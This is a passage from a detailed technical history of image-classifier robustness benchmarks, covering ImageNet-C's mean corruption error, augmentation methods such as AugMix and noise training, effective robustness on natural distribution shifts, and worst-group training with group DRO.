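That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. AlexNet's published error rates average 79% over the 15 corruption types, and ResNet-50's average about 61%. AlexNet's accuracy therefore falls 35 points, from 56.5% to 21%, and ResNet-50's falls 37 points, from 76.1% to about 39%. But AlexNet keeps only 37% of its clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 keeps 51%. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, define a robustness score as this ratio, and by that measure ResNet-50 is clearly more robust. Subtraction favours a classifier with little accuracy to lose, so one that got every image wrong, clean or corrupted, would have a perfect relative mCE of 0.

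Even so, the two scores showed differences that clean accuracy did not. DenseNet-121, a network whose layers reuse the outputs of earlier ones, makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%) but has a lower mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8). ResNeXt-101, a larger network, had an mCE of 62.2, a relative mCE of 80.1 and a clean error of 21.0%, so the stagnation from AlexNet to ResNet-50 did not extend to every design of the time.

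### What the equal weights do

The definition weights corruptions by how often they occur, but the mCE calculation uses no frequencies. Frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression, and the thickest fog as much as the thinnest. Drenkow and colleagues objected that equal weights may not reflect natural conditions, which occur "with widely varying frequencies and consequences".

Equal weights have advantages over weights based on how often each corruption occurs. Frequencies differ between users, and for most users, weighting by them would barely count rare corruptions, such as fog for the street camera that encounters it 1% of the time. Drenkow and colleagues themselves treat robustness as how a model handles improbable images, and they recommend tests that deliberately include more of these than occur in the world. ImageNet-C does this, but as a result its score doesn't predict the error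 rate any particular user will see.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors then alters the weights again. The aim, as *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) explains it, is to give the corruptions roughly similar shares in the total. Write $\bar{E}_c$ for a classifier's error rate on type $c$, averaged over the five severities. The score is then

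$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{15\,\bar{E}^{\text{AlexNet}}_c}\,\bar{E}^f_c,$$

so a point of error counts for more where AlexNet did well. One point on brightness changes mCE by 0.118 points, and one point on impulse noise by 0.072.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, in which case mCE becomes the average error rate. Any baseline gives a usable scale, but the choice can change a ranking. Suppose one team cuts a classifier's error on brightness by 10 points, and another cuts the same classifier's error on impulse noise by 15. With AlexNet as the baseline, the brightness team ranks higher because it lowers mCE by 1.18 points and the noise team lowers it by 1.08. With a baseline that is always wrong, the reductions are 0.67 and 1.00, so the noise team ranks higher.

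Researchers used different baselines. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports mCE on small images relative to an ordinarily trained network. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses a baseline with 100% error and averages over 19 corruption types, including the four meant for development. Scores also differ for ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Hendrycks and Dietterich list it at 76.7 on their public leaderboard, but note that one team's own version started from 80.6, so the team's method had helped more than its rank suggested. These two scores differ by 3.9 points, and several neighbouring entries on the leaderboard are less than four points apart.

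### Equal averages and unequal failures

ImageNet-C's mean corruption error (mCE) averages over images, then severities, then corruption types, and never takes a worst case. Two classifiers with the same score can therefore fail very differently, as the two street-camera models did. Suppose classifier A has a corruption error of 75 on all 15 types, while classifier B has 72 on 14 of them and 117 on fog. Both have an mCE of 75, because $(14\times72+117)/15=75$. Corruption error is a percentage of AlexNet's error, and AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of the foggy images, so A misclassifies about 61% of them and B about 96%.

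The published results contain a milder case. VGG-19 with batch normalisation, an older network with an added step that stabilises training, has an mCE of 81.6, which is better than the 84.7 of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. ResNet-18 is better when the two are ranked by their highest corruption error, with 91 against 94 for VGG-19. Both networks have their highest actual error rate on impulse noise, and there VGG-19 is again better, at about 81% against 84%. Anyone who wanted a worst-corruption score would therefore have to decide whether to divide the error rates by AlexNet's first.

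ImageNet-C also allowed a worst-case score, since the maximum of its 75 error rates is as easy to compute as the mean. Hendrycks and Dietterich published all 15 corruption errors for the networks they compared. Their leaderboard lists only mCE and clean error, but they ask readers in a note to look up the 15 results in each paper, because some methods help on some corruptions and hurt on others.

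Because mCE averages over many kinds of corruption, it exposed a method that could have looked successful in a test on noise alone. When Hendrycks and Dietterich cleaned each image with a standard noise-removal program before classifying it, ResNet-50's mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggested that the program had smoothed away fine detail from images that had no noise, which outweighed the gains on noisy ones.

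Some of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types overlap, so they are not 15 independent tests. Laugros and colleagues trained one copy of a network on images with one corruption and another copy on images with a second, then measured how robust each copy had become to the corruption it had not seen. Two corruptions overlap if training on either one helps with the other. They found that the noises overlap strongly, and that the blurs, noises, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, overlap to a significant degree.

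A method that helps with one of these types therefore tends to improve scores on several. Laugros and colleagues grouped the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation together and put the other seven types in a second group. Four methods known to lower mCE reduced the average corruption error by 10 to 22 points on the first group and by 5 to 10 on the second. The first group makes up eight fifteenths of the score, so a team that wants a better rank has more reason to work on texture than on fog, snow or brightness. Three of the four methods did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 when a random square or a coloured border covered part of the image, and neither of these corruptions overlaps with any in ImageNet-C.

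### ImageNet-P and unstable answers

The 2019 paper introduced a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, which tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same as an image changes slightly. From each validation image a program makes a sequence of more than 30 frames, in which, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel at a time. There are ten kinds of change. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the *flip probability* for a kind of change $p$ is

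$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big],$$

the share of steps at which the answer changes. In sequences of random noise, the comparison is with the clean first frame instead of the previous one. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the *flip rate*, and the average over the ten kinds of change is the *mean flip rate* (mFR).

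ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps when the image gradually grew or shrank. ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 58.0. The flip rate does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so a classifier that gave the same wrong answer to every image would get the best possible score, 0.

On a small version of ImageNet-P, the defence adversarial logit pairing cut the average flip probability by 41%, even though attackers had already got past it. Hendrycks and Dietterich argued that its failure against attackers was no reason to discard it. A defence that fails in the worst case can still help on average, which is also a reason not to treat a good average as evidence of security.

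ImageNet-P attracted fewer leaderboard entries than ImageNet-C. A 2025 copy of the project's page lists nine methods besides the ResNet-50 baseline for ImageNet-C and two for ImageNet-P. Computing time may be part of the explanation. Hendrycks and Dietterich limited the number of changes to ten to save time, but ten sequences of 30 frames for each of 50,000 images still come to 15 million frames, four times as many images as ImageNet-C has. Researchers may also have been less interested in a score that ignores whether predictions are correct. But two short lists on one page are weak evidence, and other researchers did use ImageNet-P. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019), for example, reports scores on both datasets.

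### The copies

Hendrycks and Dietterich made the first variants of ImageNet-C themselves. CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, and other variants cover CIFAR-100 and reduced versions of ImageNet. They recommended the smaller datasets for quick experiments, although they had found in their 2018 draft that results on 32×32-pixel images, the size used in CIFAR-10, did not predict robustness on larger ones.

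Other researchers built corruption benchmarks for new tasks. Laugros and colleagues list examples for scene classification, eye-tracking and object detection, in which a model must also locate the objects. Michaelis and colleagues' 2019 detection benchmark applies the same 15 types of corruption to everyday photographs and street scenes.

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes several later sets of corruptions for ImageNet. One consists of ten corruptions chosen to look as different as possible from the original 15. ImageNet-3DCC uses the depth of the scene, so that fog thickens with distance, and another set combines corruptions in pairs. LAION-C, from 2025, is for models that have made ImageNet-C too easy.

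Averaging over corruptions spread with the benchmark's format. Wang and colleagues, following the 2019 paper, define corruption robustness as average performance over a set of corruptions. The exact formula, mCE, caught on more slowly. Drenkow and colleagues found that 7 of the image classification studies in their review used mCE and 28 used plain accuracy, though their search went back to 2012 and so included work older than the benchmark.

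Researchers have since applied the format to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) applied 19 corruption types at five severities to the images in 849 multiple-choice questions and tested 13 models. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy. Some wrong answers became right, often with little support from the probabilities the model gave to the options, while answers that had been right lost support. A single accuracy figure would not show both changes, so they scored originally right and originally wrong answers separately. They kept only questions on which corruption changed the answers of three small models, so their test is good at telling models apart but unsuitable for estimating how often a model errs in ordinary use.

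## 2019–2021: raising the corruption score and testing whether the gains carried over

ImageNet-C's rules discouraged training on its 15 corruptions, so most teams that wanted a lower mean corruption error (mCE) used *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the training images. They looked for alterations that would also protect a network against corruptions it had never seen. By the middle of 2020 they had cut ResNet-50's mCE by almost a third. It was less clear whether the networks had become robust in general or only to corruptions that resembled those in the test.

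### Mixing altered copies

AugMix is a recipe for making such copies. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, took simple editing operations from AutoAugment, such as rotating a picture, sliding it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels. For each training image $x$, the program does the following:

1. It makes three altered copies. For each one it draws up to three operations at random and applies them one after another.
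2. It blends the three copies pixel by pixel, with random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. It blends the result with the original image, which gets a random share $m$ between 0 and 1.

$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

Here $\mathrm{chain}_i$ is the $i$-th sequence of operations. A long sequence of edits soon makes a photograph unrealistic, and training on a single fixed edit tends to teach a network to handle only that edit. Blending several short sequences with the original adds variety while keeping the object recognisable.

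The program makes two such mixtures of every image, and training penalises the network for treating them differently. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the network assigns to the categories for the original and the two mixtures. The loss is then

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}\big[p_j\,\|\,M\big],\qquad M=\tfrac13(p_0+p_1+p_2),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M]$ measures how far $p$ lies from the average $M$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the three answers agree, the penalty is zero.

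AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, with lower error on all 15 corruptions, and cut its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. An experiment on CIFAR-10-C, which uses small images, tested the parts of the method separately. Ordinary training gave an error of 26.9%. Random sequences of edits alone cut this to 17.0%, and adding the penalty brought it to 14.7%. Blending without the penalty gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. On ImageNet, adding training pictures repainted in the style of other images lowered the mCE further, to 64.9, but raised the clean error to 25.2%, worse than ordinary training.

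To keep the test corruptions new to the network, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped AutoAugment's operations for contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and blanking out part of the image. They also used no noise or blur. But it is hard to separate training augmentations completely from test corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that AugMix reduces the number of colour levels, which looks much like JPEG compression, one of the test corruptions.

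### Training on noise

Rusak and colleagues used a simpler method, training on noisy images. Several earlier teams had found that this helped against noise and little else, but Rusak and colleagues tuned the strength of the noise more carefully and left half of each training batch clean. At the best strength, Gaussian noise lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 77 to 64, which beat almost every published method they could find for that network.

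They then looked for the most harmful noise. A second, small network generated the noise and learned to fool the classifier, while the classifier learned to resist it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\,\ell(x+\delta;y;F_\theta).$$

The generator has weights $\phi$ and draws noise $\delta$ of a fixed overall size from the distribution $p_\phi$. Madry's adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation of each image separately, whereas this method learns one noise distribution for all images and averages over random draws from it. It therefore lies between the average case and the worst case. The method brought the mCE to 62.

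Because the test includes Gaussian noise, Rusak and colleagues put the scores of models trained on it in brackets and also reported accuracy without the three noise types. Gaussian-noise training raised accuracy from 39.2% to 49.4% on all 15 types, but only from 42.3% to 47.1% on the other 12. It also lowered mCE from 77 to 64. Based on the rounded corruption errors, the three noise types account for more than half of that drop, though they make up a fifth of the test. Replacing Gaussian noise with the generated noise added 1.7 points of accuracy on the full test and 0.6 on the 12 other types.

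They also trained a network on speckle noise, one of the four development corruptions. Its mCE fell to 68, although it never trained on any of the 15 test corruptions. But about 70% of the improvement came from Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and its scores on fog, brightness and zoom blur did not change. A team could thus avoid all the forbidden corruptions and still train on something very close to three of them.

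### Adapting to the test images

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, kept the network's weights fixed and changed how it was tested. Nearly all the leading image networks used *batch normalisation*, which subtracts the mean of a layer's signals and divides by their spread so that the next layer receives them on a steady scale. In ordinary use, the means and spreads come from the training set. Fog or noise in an image shifts the signals, so the stored means and spreads no longer fit, and every later layer receives input on a scale it was not trained to handle.

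Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the figures from the corrupted test images themselves, which requires no labels. Where they had only a few images, they blended old and new:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t.$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the stored mean, $\mu_t$ is the mean over $n$ test images, and $N$ is the number of images the stored mean counts as. They blended the variances in the same way. With $N=16$ and one test image, the new image has a weight of only 1/17, but that can still help.

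Schneider and colleagues adapted ResNet-50 to corrupted images by re-estimating its batch normalization statistics. Adapting to a single image lowered the network's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. Using eight images lowered it to 65.0, and using all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity lowered it to 62.2. Because the weights did not change, they concluded that the features the network relies on are still present in the corrupted images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reported gains from the same technique at about the same time.

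The table collects the scores for ResNet-50.

| Method | Source | mCE before | mCE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Hendrycks and colleagues | 80.6 | 68.4 |
| AugMix with restyled images | Hendrycks and colleagues | 80.6 | 64.9 |
| Gaussian-noise training | Rusak and colleagues | 77 | 64 |
| Generated-noise training | Rusak and colleagues | 77 | 62 |
| Re-estimated normalisation, 8 images | Schneider and colleagues | 76.7 | 65.0 |
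| Re-estimated normalisation, all images | Schneider and colleagues | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| AugMix, then re-estimation with thousands of images | Schneider and colleagues | 65.3 | 51.0 |

The teams started from different versions of ResNet-50, so only the change within each row is reliable. The AugMix paper reported a score of 68.4, but Schneider and colleagues measured 65.3 when they tested the released network. Depending on which score is used, noise training beats AugMix either clearly or barely.

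The scores in the last three rows were also measured under different conditions from the others. In ImageNet-C as Hendrycks and Dietterich designed it, the network classifies each picture on its own. Re-estimation gives it a batch of pictures that all have the same corruption at the same severity. Schneider and colleagues argued that this is often realistic, since a car in a hailstorm or a factory camera with dirt on its lens encounters the same corruption for a long time, and that the usual score therefore underestimates what a network can do in "many (but not all)" applications. A website that receives photographs from thousands of strangers has no such batch. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities, re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. They proposed reporting the adapted scores alongside the original one.

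They also warned that a network robust to the common corruptions might still fail on something slightly different, such as surface reflections, and that more robust models could lead people to trust machine vision too much.

### Gains on noise and losses in fog

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues explained why training on noise can help against some corruptions and hurt in fog. The Fourier transform breaks an image down into striped patterns. Broad stripes, or low frequencies, carry the gradual changes of light across the picture, and fine stripes, or high frequencies, carry edges and texture. Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean image $x$ from its corrupted copy $C(x)$ and measured how much of the difference lay in the fine stripes:

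$$\frac{\lVert H(C(x)-x)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(x)-x\rVert^2},$$

where $H$ keeps only the highest frequencies. Noise has a high share. Fog and reduced contrast have a low one, because they mostly change the broad patterns.

They then compared four ways of training on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column gives mCE, scaled so that ordinary training is 100.

| Training | Mean accuracy | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | Lowest accuracy on any type | mCE |
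|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 68 | 90 | 82 | 54 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 83 | 92 | 72 | 57 | 57 | 98 |
| Adversarial | 81 | 83 | 73 | 77 | 69 | 108 |
| AutoAugment | 86 | 78 | 95 | 95 | 71 | 64 |

Gaussian-noise training raised mean accuracy by six points, but accuracy on contrast fell by 25 points and accuracy on fog by 18. Whether adversarial training beats ordinary training also depends on the summary measure. Its mean accuracy is four points higher and its lowest accuracy on any corruption is 15 points higher, but its mCE is worse. The mCE is worse because it measures error relative to a baseline, here the ordinary network, which made few mistakes in fog. Adversarial training raised the error in fog from 10% to 27%, which counts as 2.7 times the baseline.

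Yin and colleagues added one striped pattern at a time to the test images to see where each network was weak. The ordinary network failed on almost everything except the broadest stripes. Noise training and adversarial training both greatly improved results on fine stripes but worsened them on the broadest. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two networks when the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies.

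Their explanation is that noise drowns out fine detail, so a network trained on noise learns to rely on broad patterns instead, which fog and low contrast damage. Fine detail is otherwise useful to networks. Those trained and tested on ImageNet pictures stripped of all but their finest detail, which people can hardly see, could still get more than 50% right.

Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, a mostly low-frequency corruption, and it became worse at classifying foggy images. At the highest severity its accuracy was 46%, against 74% for the ordinary network. They suggested that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns because natural images consist mostly of broad patterns. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to low-frequency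 corruptions as harder to achieve.

Adversarial training, which prepares a network for the worst small change to each pixel, can severely reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, and found 4.6% accuracy on foggy images, compared with 49.1% for the ordinary version. On images with reduced contrast, accuracy was 9.3%, compared with 42.8%.

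Noise training can reduce accuracy on images with fog or reduced contrast, by an amount that depends on the recipe. When Yin and colleagues added noise to every training image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 57% to 47% in fog and from 44% to 36% on reduced contrast. When Rusak and colleagues left half the images clean, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% in fog and did not change on reduced contrast.

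AutoAugment had the highest mean in the table, although its designers had tuned it for clean accuracy and Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations. It improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, which Yin and colleagues took as a reason to train on varied alterations. But they found that AutoAugment weakened the network at some frequencies, and they expected that benchmarks would need to change as methods improved.

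### Corruptions unlike the training images

AugMix excluded operations that overlapped by name with the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is too weak. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of edit, and tested them all on motion blur, which none had trained on. Networks trained on geometric edits, such as sliding the picture sideways, did much better than an ordinary network, while networks trained on colour edits did no better. The geometric edits helped because overlaying several shifted copies of an image, as the AugMix-style training did, produces something very like a blur.

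They wanted to measure this likeness. For each alteration $t$ they computed $f(t)$, the average change it causes in the internal features of an ordinarily trained network. The distance between a training method and a test corruption $c$ is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}[f(c)]\big\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a large random sample of the alterations the method produces. The formula uses the nearest alteration, and not the average one, because a few similar examples seem to be enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise had almost disappeared from the mixture.

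Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on all 512 subsets of nine common image edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained with edits that came closer to a corruption generally made fewer errors on it. Brightness was one of the exceptions, possibly because it varies so much between ordinary pictures.

If the gains come from training images that resemble the test corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble those images less. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, including checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves, and kept the ten whose features lay furthest from those of ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would do about as badly on the new set, ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$, as on the old one. They fixed the selection procedure before looking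 at any augmentation method's results.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$ | Gain over ordinary training, old set | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Restyled images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
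| Generated noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to one square of each image, and DeepAugment distorts each image inside a neural network instead of editing its pixels. The last two rows use networks released by other teams and trained with different settings, so their gains over the ordinary network are rougher estimates than the rest.

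Patch Gaussian and AugMix are level on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps about three fifths of its gain and Patch Gaussian an eighth. A team choosing between them by the ImageNet-C ranking could not have foreseen this difference. The new corruptions were not harder for every network. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that owed their robustness mainly to something other than data augmentation, such as their architecture or more training data. Three did better on the new corruptions, one did the same and one did slightly worse.

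ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$ has the same weakness as the benchmark it was built to check, because its ten corruption types are also a small sample. Without two of them, checkerboard and one kind of speckled noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Even the strongest method in the table improved one noise type by 31 points but inverse sparkles by little more than two.

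Mintun and colleagues compared training for corruption robustness to an ordinary learning problem, with the training augmentations as the training set and the test corruptions as the test set. ImageNet-C then has a test set of 15 items. Standard practice would be to hold out a second group of corruptions, unlike the first, until the end. Mintun and colleagues noted that the four development corruptions are too similar to the main 15 to serve this purpose, which fits Rusak and colleagues' result with speckle noise.

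Some later methods aimed for broad robustness from the start. For example, Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, generated training images using simple, very general families of random transformations, but still found a trade-off between robustness to corruptions and ordinary accuracy.

### Images that nobody damaged

A network can also meet unfamiliar conditions in pictures that no program has altered. Four test sets of such images came into wide use:

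| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs from Recht and colleagues' 2019 rebuild of the ImageNet test set |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs of objects in varied scenes, with 113 of its 313 categories shared with ImageNet |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs in 200 categories, keeping only those that a ResNet-50 got wrong |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 categories |

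Re-estimating the normalisation statistics, which had cut ResNet-50's corruption score so sharply, did little on most of these datasets. Schneider and colleagues found no gain on ImageNetV2, and the error on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%. The error fell from 78.2% to 76.0% on ObjectNet, and from 63.8% to 59.9% on ImageNet-R, whose pictures differ more systematically from photographs.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked the same question about methods from across the field. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, making about a billion predictions. The models included 78 built without special attention to robustness, 86 that used an explicit robustness method, and 30 trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set. The conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, adversarial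 attacks, restyled images and seven natural shifts, meaning test sets of unmodified images.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues began by separating robustness from accuracy. In their example, model $f_a$ gets 80% right on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model $f_b$ gets 90% and 76%. Model $f_b$ is more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops 14 points while $f_a$'s drops only five, so they wanted to call $f_a$ more robust.

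The size of the drop is a poor measure by itself, as relative mCE had shown, so Taori and colleagues compared each model with what one would expect from its standard accuracy. They plotted the 78 ordinary models with standard accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. On ImageNetV2 the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, once they had stretched both scales near 0% and 100%. (Researchers later found similar lines on other collections of shifted data.) Write $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts at standard accuracy $x$. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is then

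$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

with $\mathrm{acc}_1$ the accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ the accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose the line predicts 68% for a model like $f_a$ and 79% for a model like $f_b$. Then $f_a$ has an effective robustness of $75-68=7$ points and $f_b$ has $76-79=-3$. An ordinary model scores about zero, however accurate it is.

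A method can score well on this measure and still be useless if it lowers both standard and shifted accuracy but leaves the model above the line. Taori and colleagues added a second measure, *relative robustness*, $\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns model $f$ into $f'$. They counted a method as useful only if both measures were positive.

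On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames, nearly all the robustness methods left models on or near the line. The main exceptions among the accurate models had been trained on much more data, and their gains were small. The best of them cut the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. More data did not always help, and one model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of $-0.23$ points. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. They guessed that the variety of the extra data mattered more than its amount. Results from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, later gave this idea much stronger support.

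A further test used short video clips and scored each model on the frame it handled worst among nearly identical neighbouring frames, a natural counterpart to an attacker's small perturbation. Adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on the two video collections. But adversarial training had lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 models so much that their relative robustness averaged $-8.5$ and $-0.7$ points. An ordinary ResNet-50 would usually have been more accurate, even on the worst frame.

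### Did the synthetic scores predict the natural ones?

For the models outside the ordinary group, Taori and colleagues next checked whether those with high effective robustness on synthetic tests also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for average accuracy on corruptions and $-0.05$ for adversarial attacks. They concluded that "averaging a large number of synthetic corruptions does not yield a comprehensive robustness measure".

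A correlation is hard to find on ImageNetV2, because almost every model lies on the line and there is little effective robustness to predict. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts, which strengthens the result. They also examined the synthetic tests one by one. None predicted natural robustness consistently, though brightness and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors for the sets of new photographs. Training on brightness changes or blur still did not make a model much more robust on those photographs, so doing well on these tests could indicate robustness even though training on the same corruptions did little to produce it.

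This finding meant that researchers who lowered mCE in the hope of general robustness had little evidence that they were getting it, although the score accurately measures how well a network copes with 15 kinds of image damage. Taori and colleagues did not want readers to dismiss synthetic tests, and wrote that adversarial examples remain a security problem whether or not they predict anything about new photographs.

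### A worst case that belonged to one model

Taori and colleagues found that ImageNet-A behaved unlike every other shift. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which at first makes it seem the natural test closest to a worst case. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the score expected from guessing among 200 categories. For models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

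The filter explains the bend in the curve. It removed every photograph that ResNet-50 could classify, so models with similar weaknesses start near zero, and models that make different mistakes recover quickly. On ImageNetV2 the first drop was much smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly. Taori and colleagues cited a similar case from language research. SWAG, a test of common sense, also left out the questions that existing models could answer. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later BERT, a new language model, scored 86%.

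A set of hard examples chosen against one model is a worst case for that model and doesn't change after collection, whereas an attacker would choose new examples against each new model. Rapid progress on ImageNet-A therefore shows that later models have different failures, but it is little evidence that they have fewer.

### The reply from the augmentation side

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks and co-authors defended synthetic benchmarks. They introduced ImageNet-R and DeepAugment, and reported that DeepAugment combined with AugMix set a new record on ImageNet-C, beating a model trained on 1,000 times more labelled data. The combination also had the lowest error on a set of photographs with real blur. They concluded that ImageNet-C was "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness".

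Taori and colleagues confirmed part of this with their own measure, effective robustness. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix scored 11.2 points, far more than any augmentation method had achieved on ImageNetV2. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and gained 5.7 points in plain accuracy over the model it came from. Models trained on extra data still did best, with up to 29.1 points.

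Robustness methods therefore help on some natural images, but ImageNet-C is not a reliable stand-in for the real world. Real blur is one of the shifts where gains are most likely to carry over, since four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are blurs. None of the corruptions directly resembles the drawings and sculptures in ImageNet-R, but texture is a plausible link. Noise and blur destroy a photograph's texture, and drawings and sculptures lack that texture to begin with, so a network that has learned to recognize objects without it may cope better with both. This ability gives no such advantage on ImageNetV2, whose new photographs were collected in the same way as the old ones.

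Mintun and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind for the disagreement but did not test it on real damage. They suggested that gains on a synthetic corruption should carry over to a natural one if the network represents the two similarly, and otherwise probably would not. The two groups had used different synthetic and natural sets, so both could be right about their own. Mintun and colleagues recommended looking for the artificial corruptions closest to real ones. That requires collecting real damaged images from the place where the network will be used, and the difficulty of collecting them was a large part of the reason for simulating damage.

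## 2019–2025: shift collections scored by their worst group

Some researchers stopped simulating damage and collected data in which the conditions really had changed, such as photographs from other cameras, tissue slides from other hospitals, and satellite pictures from later years. These collections record where each example came from, so a benchmark can score a model on each source separately and report the lowest result. This partly restored worst-case scoring to robustness research, though without an attacker. The lowest result covers only groups that someone listed in advance, and many benchmarks that could have reported it gave an average instead.

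### Training for the worst group

Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues gave 95% of each kind of bird its usual background in the training set. A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

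Their remedy was *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). Where empirical risk minimisation (ERM) uses the average loss over all training images, group DRO computes the average loss inside each group $g$, which has $n_g$ images, and minimises the largest of these averages:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{(x,y)\in g}\ell(x;y;F_\theta).$$

Like the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, this method chooses weights to minimize a maximum loss, but it takes the maximum over four groups instead of over every small change to each image.

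During training the program keeps an importance $q_g$ for each group, with the four values adding up to 1. At each step it raises the importance of groups with a high loss $\ell_g$,

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta\ell_h}},$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the values move. It then updates the network, multiplying each example's gradient by the importance of its group. An earlier algorithm that looked for the worst group at each step had been unstable in some of their tests.

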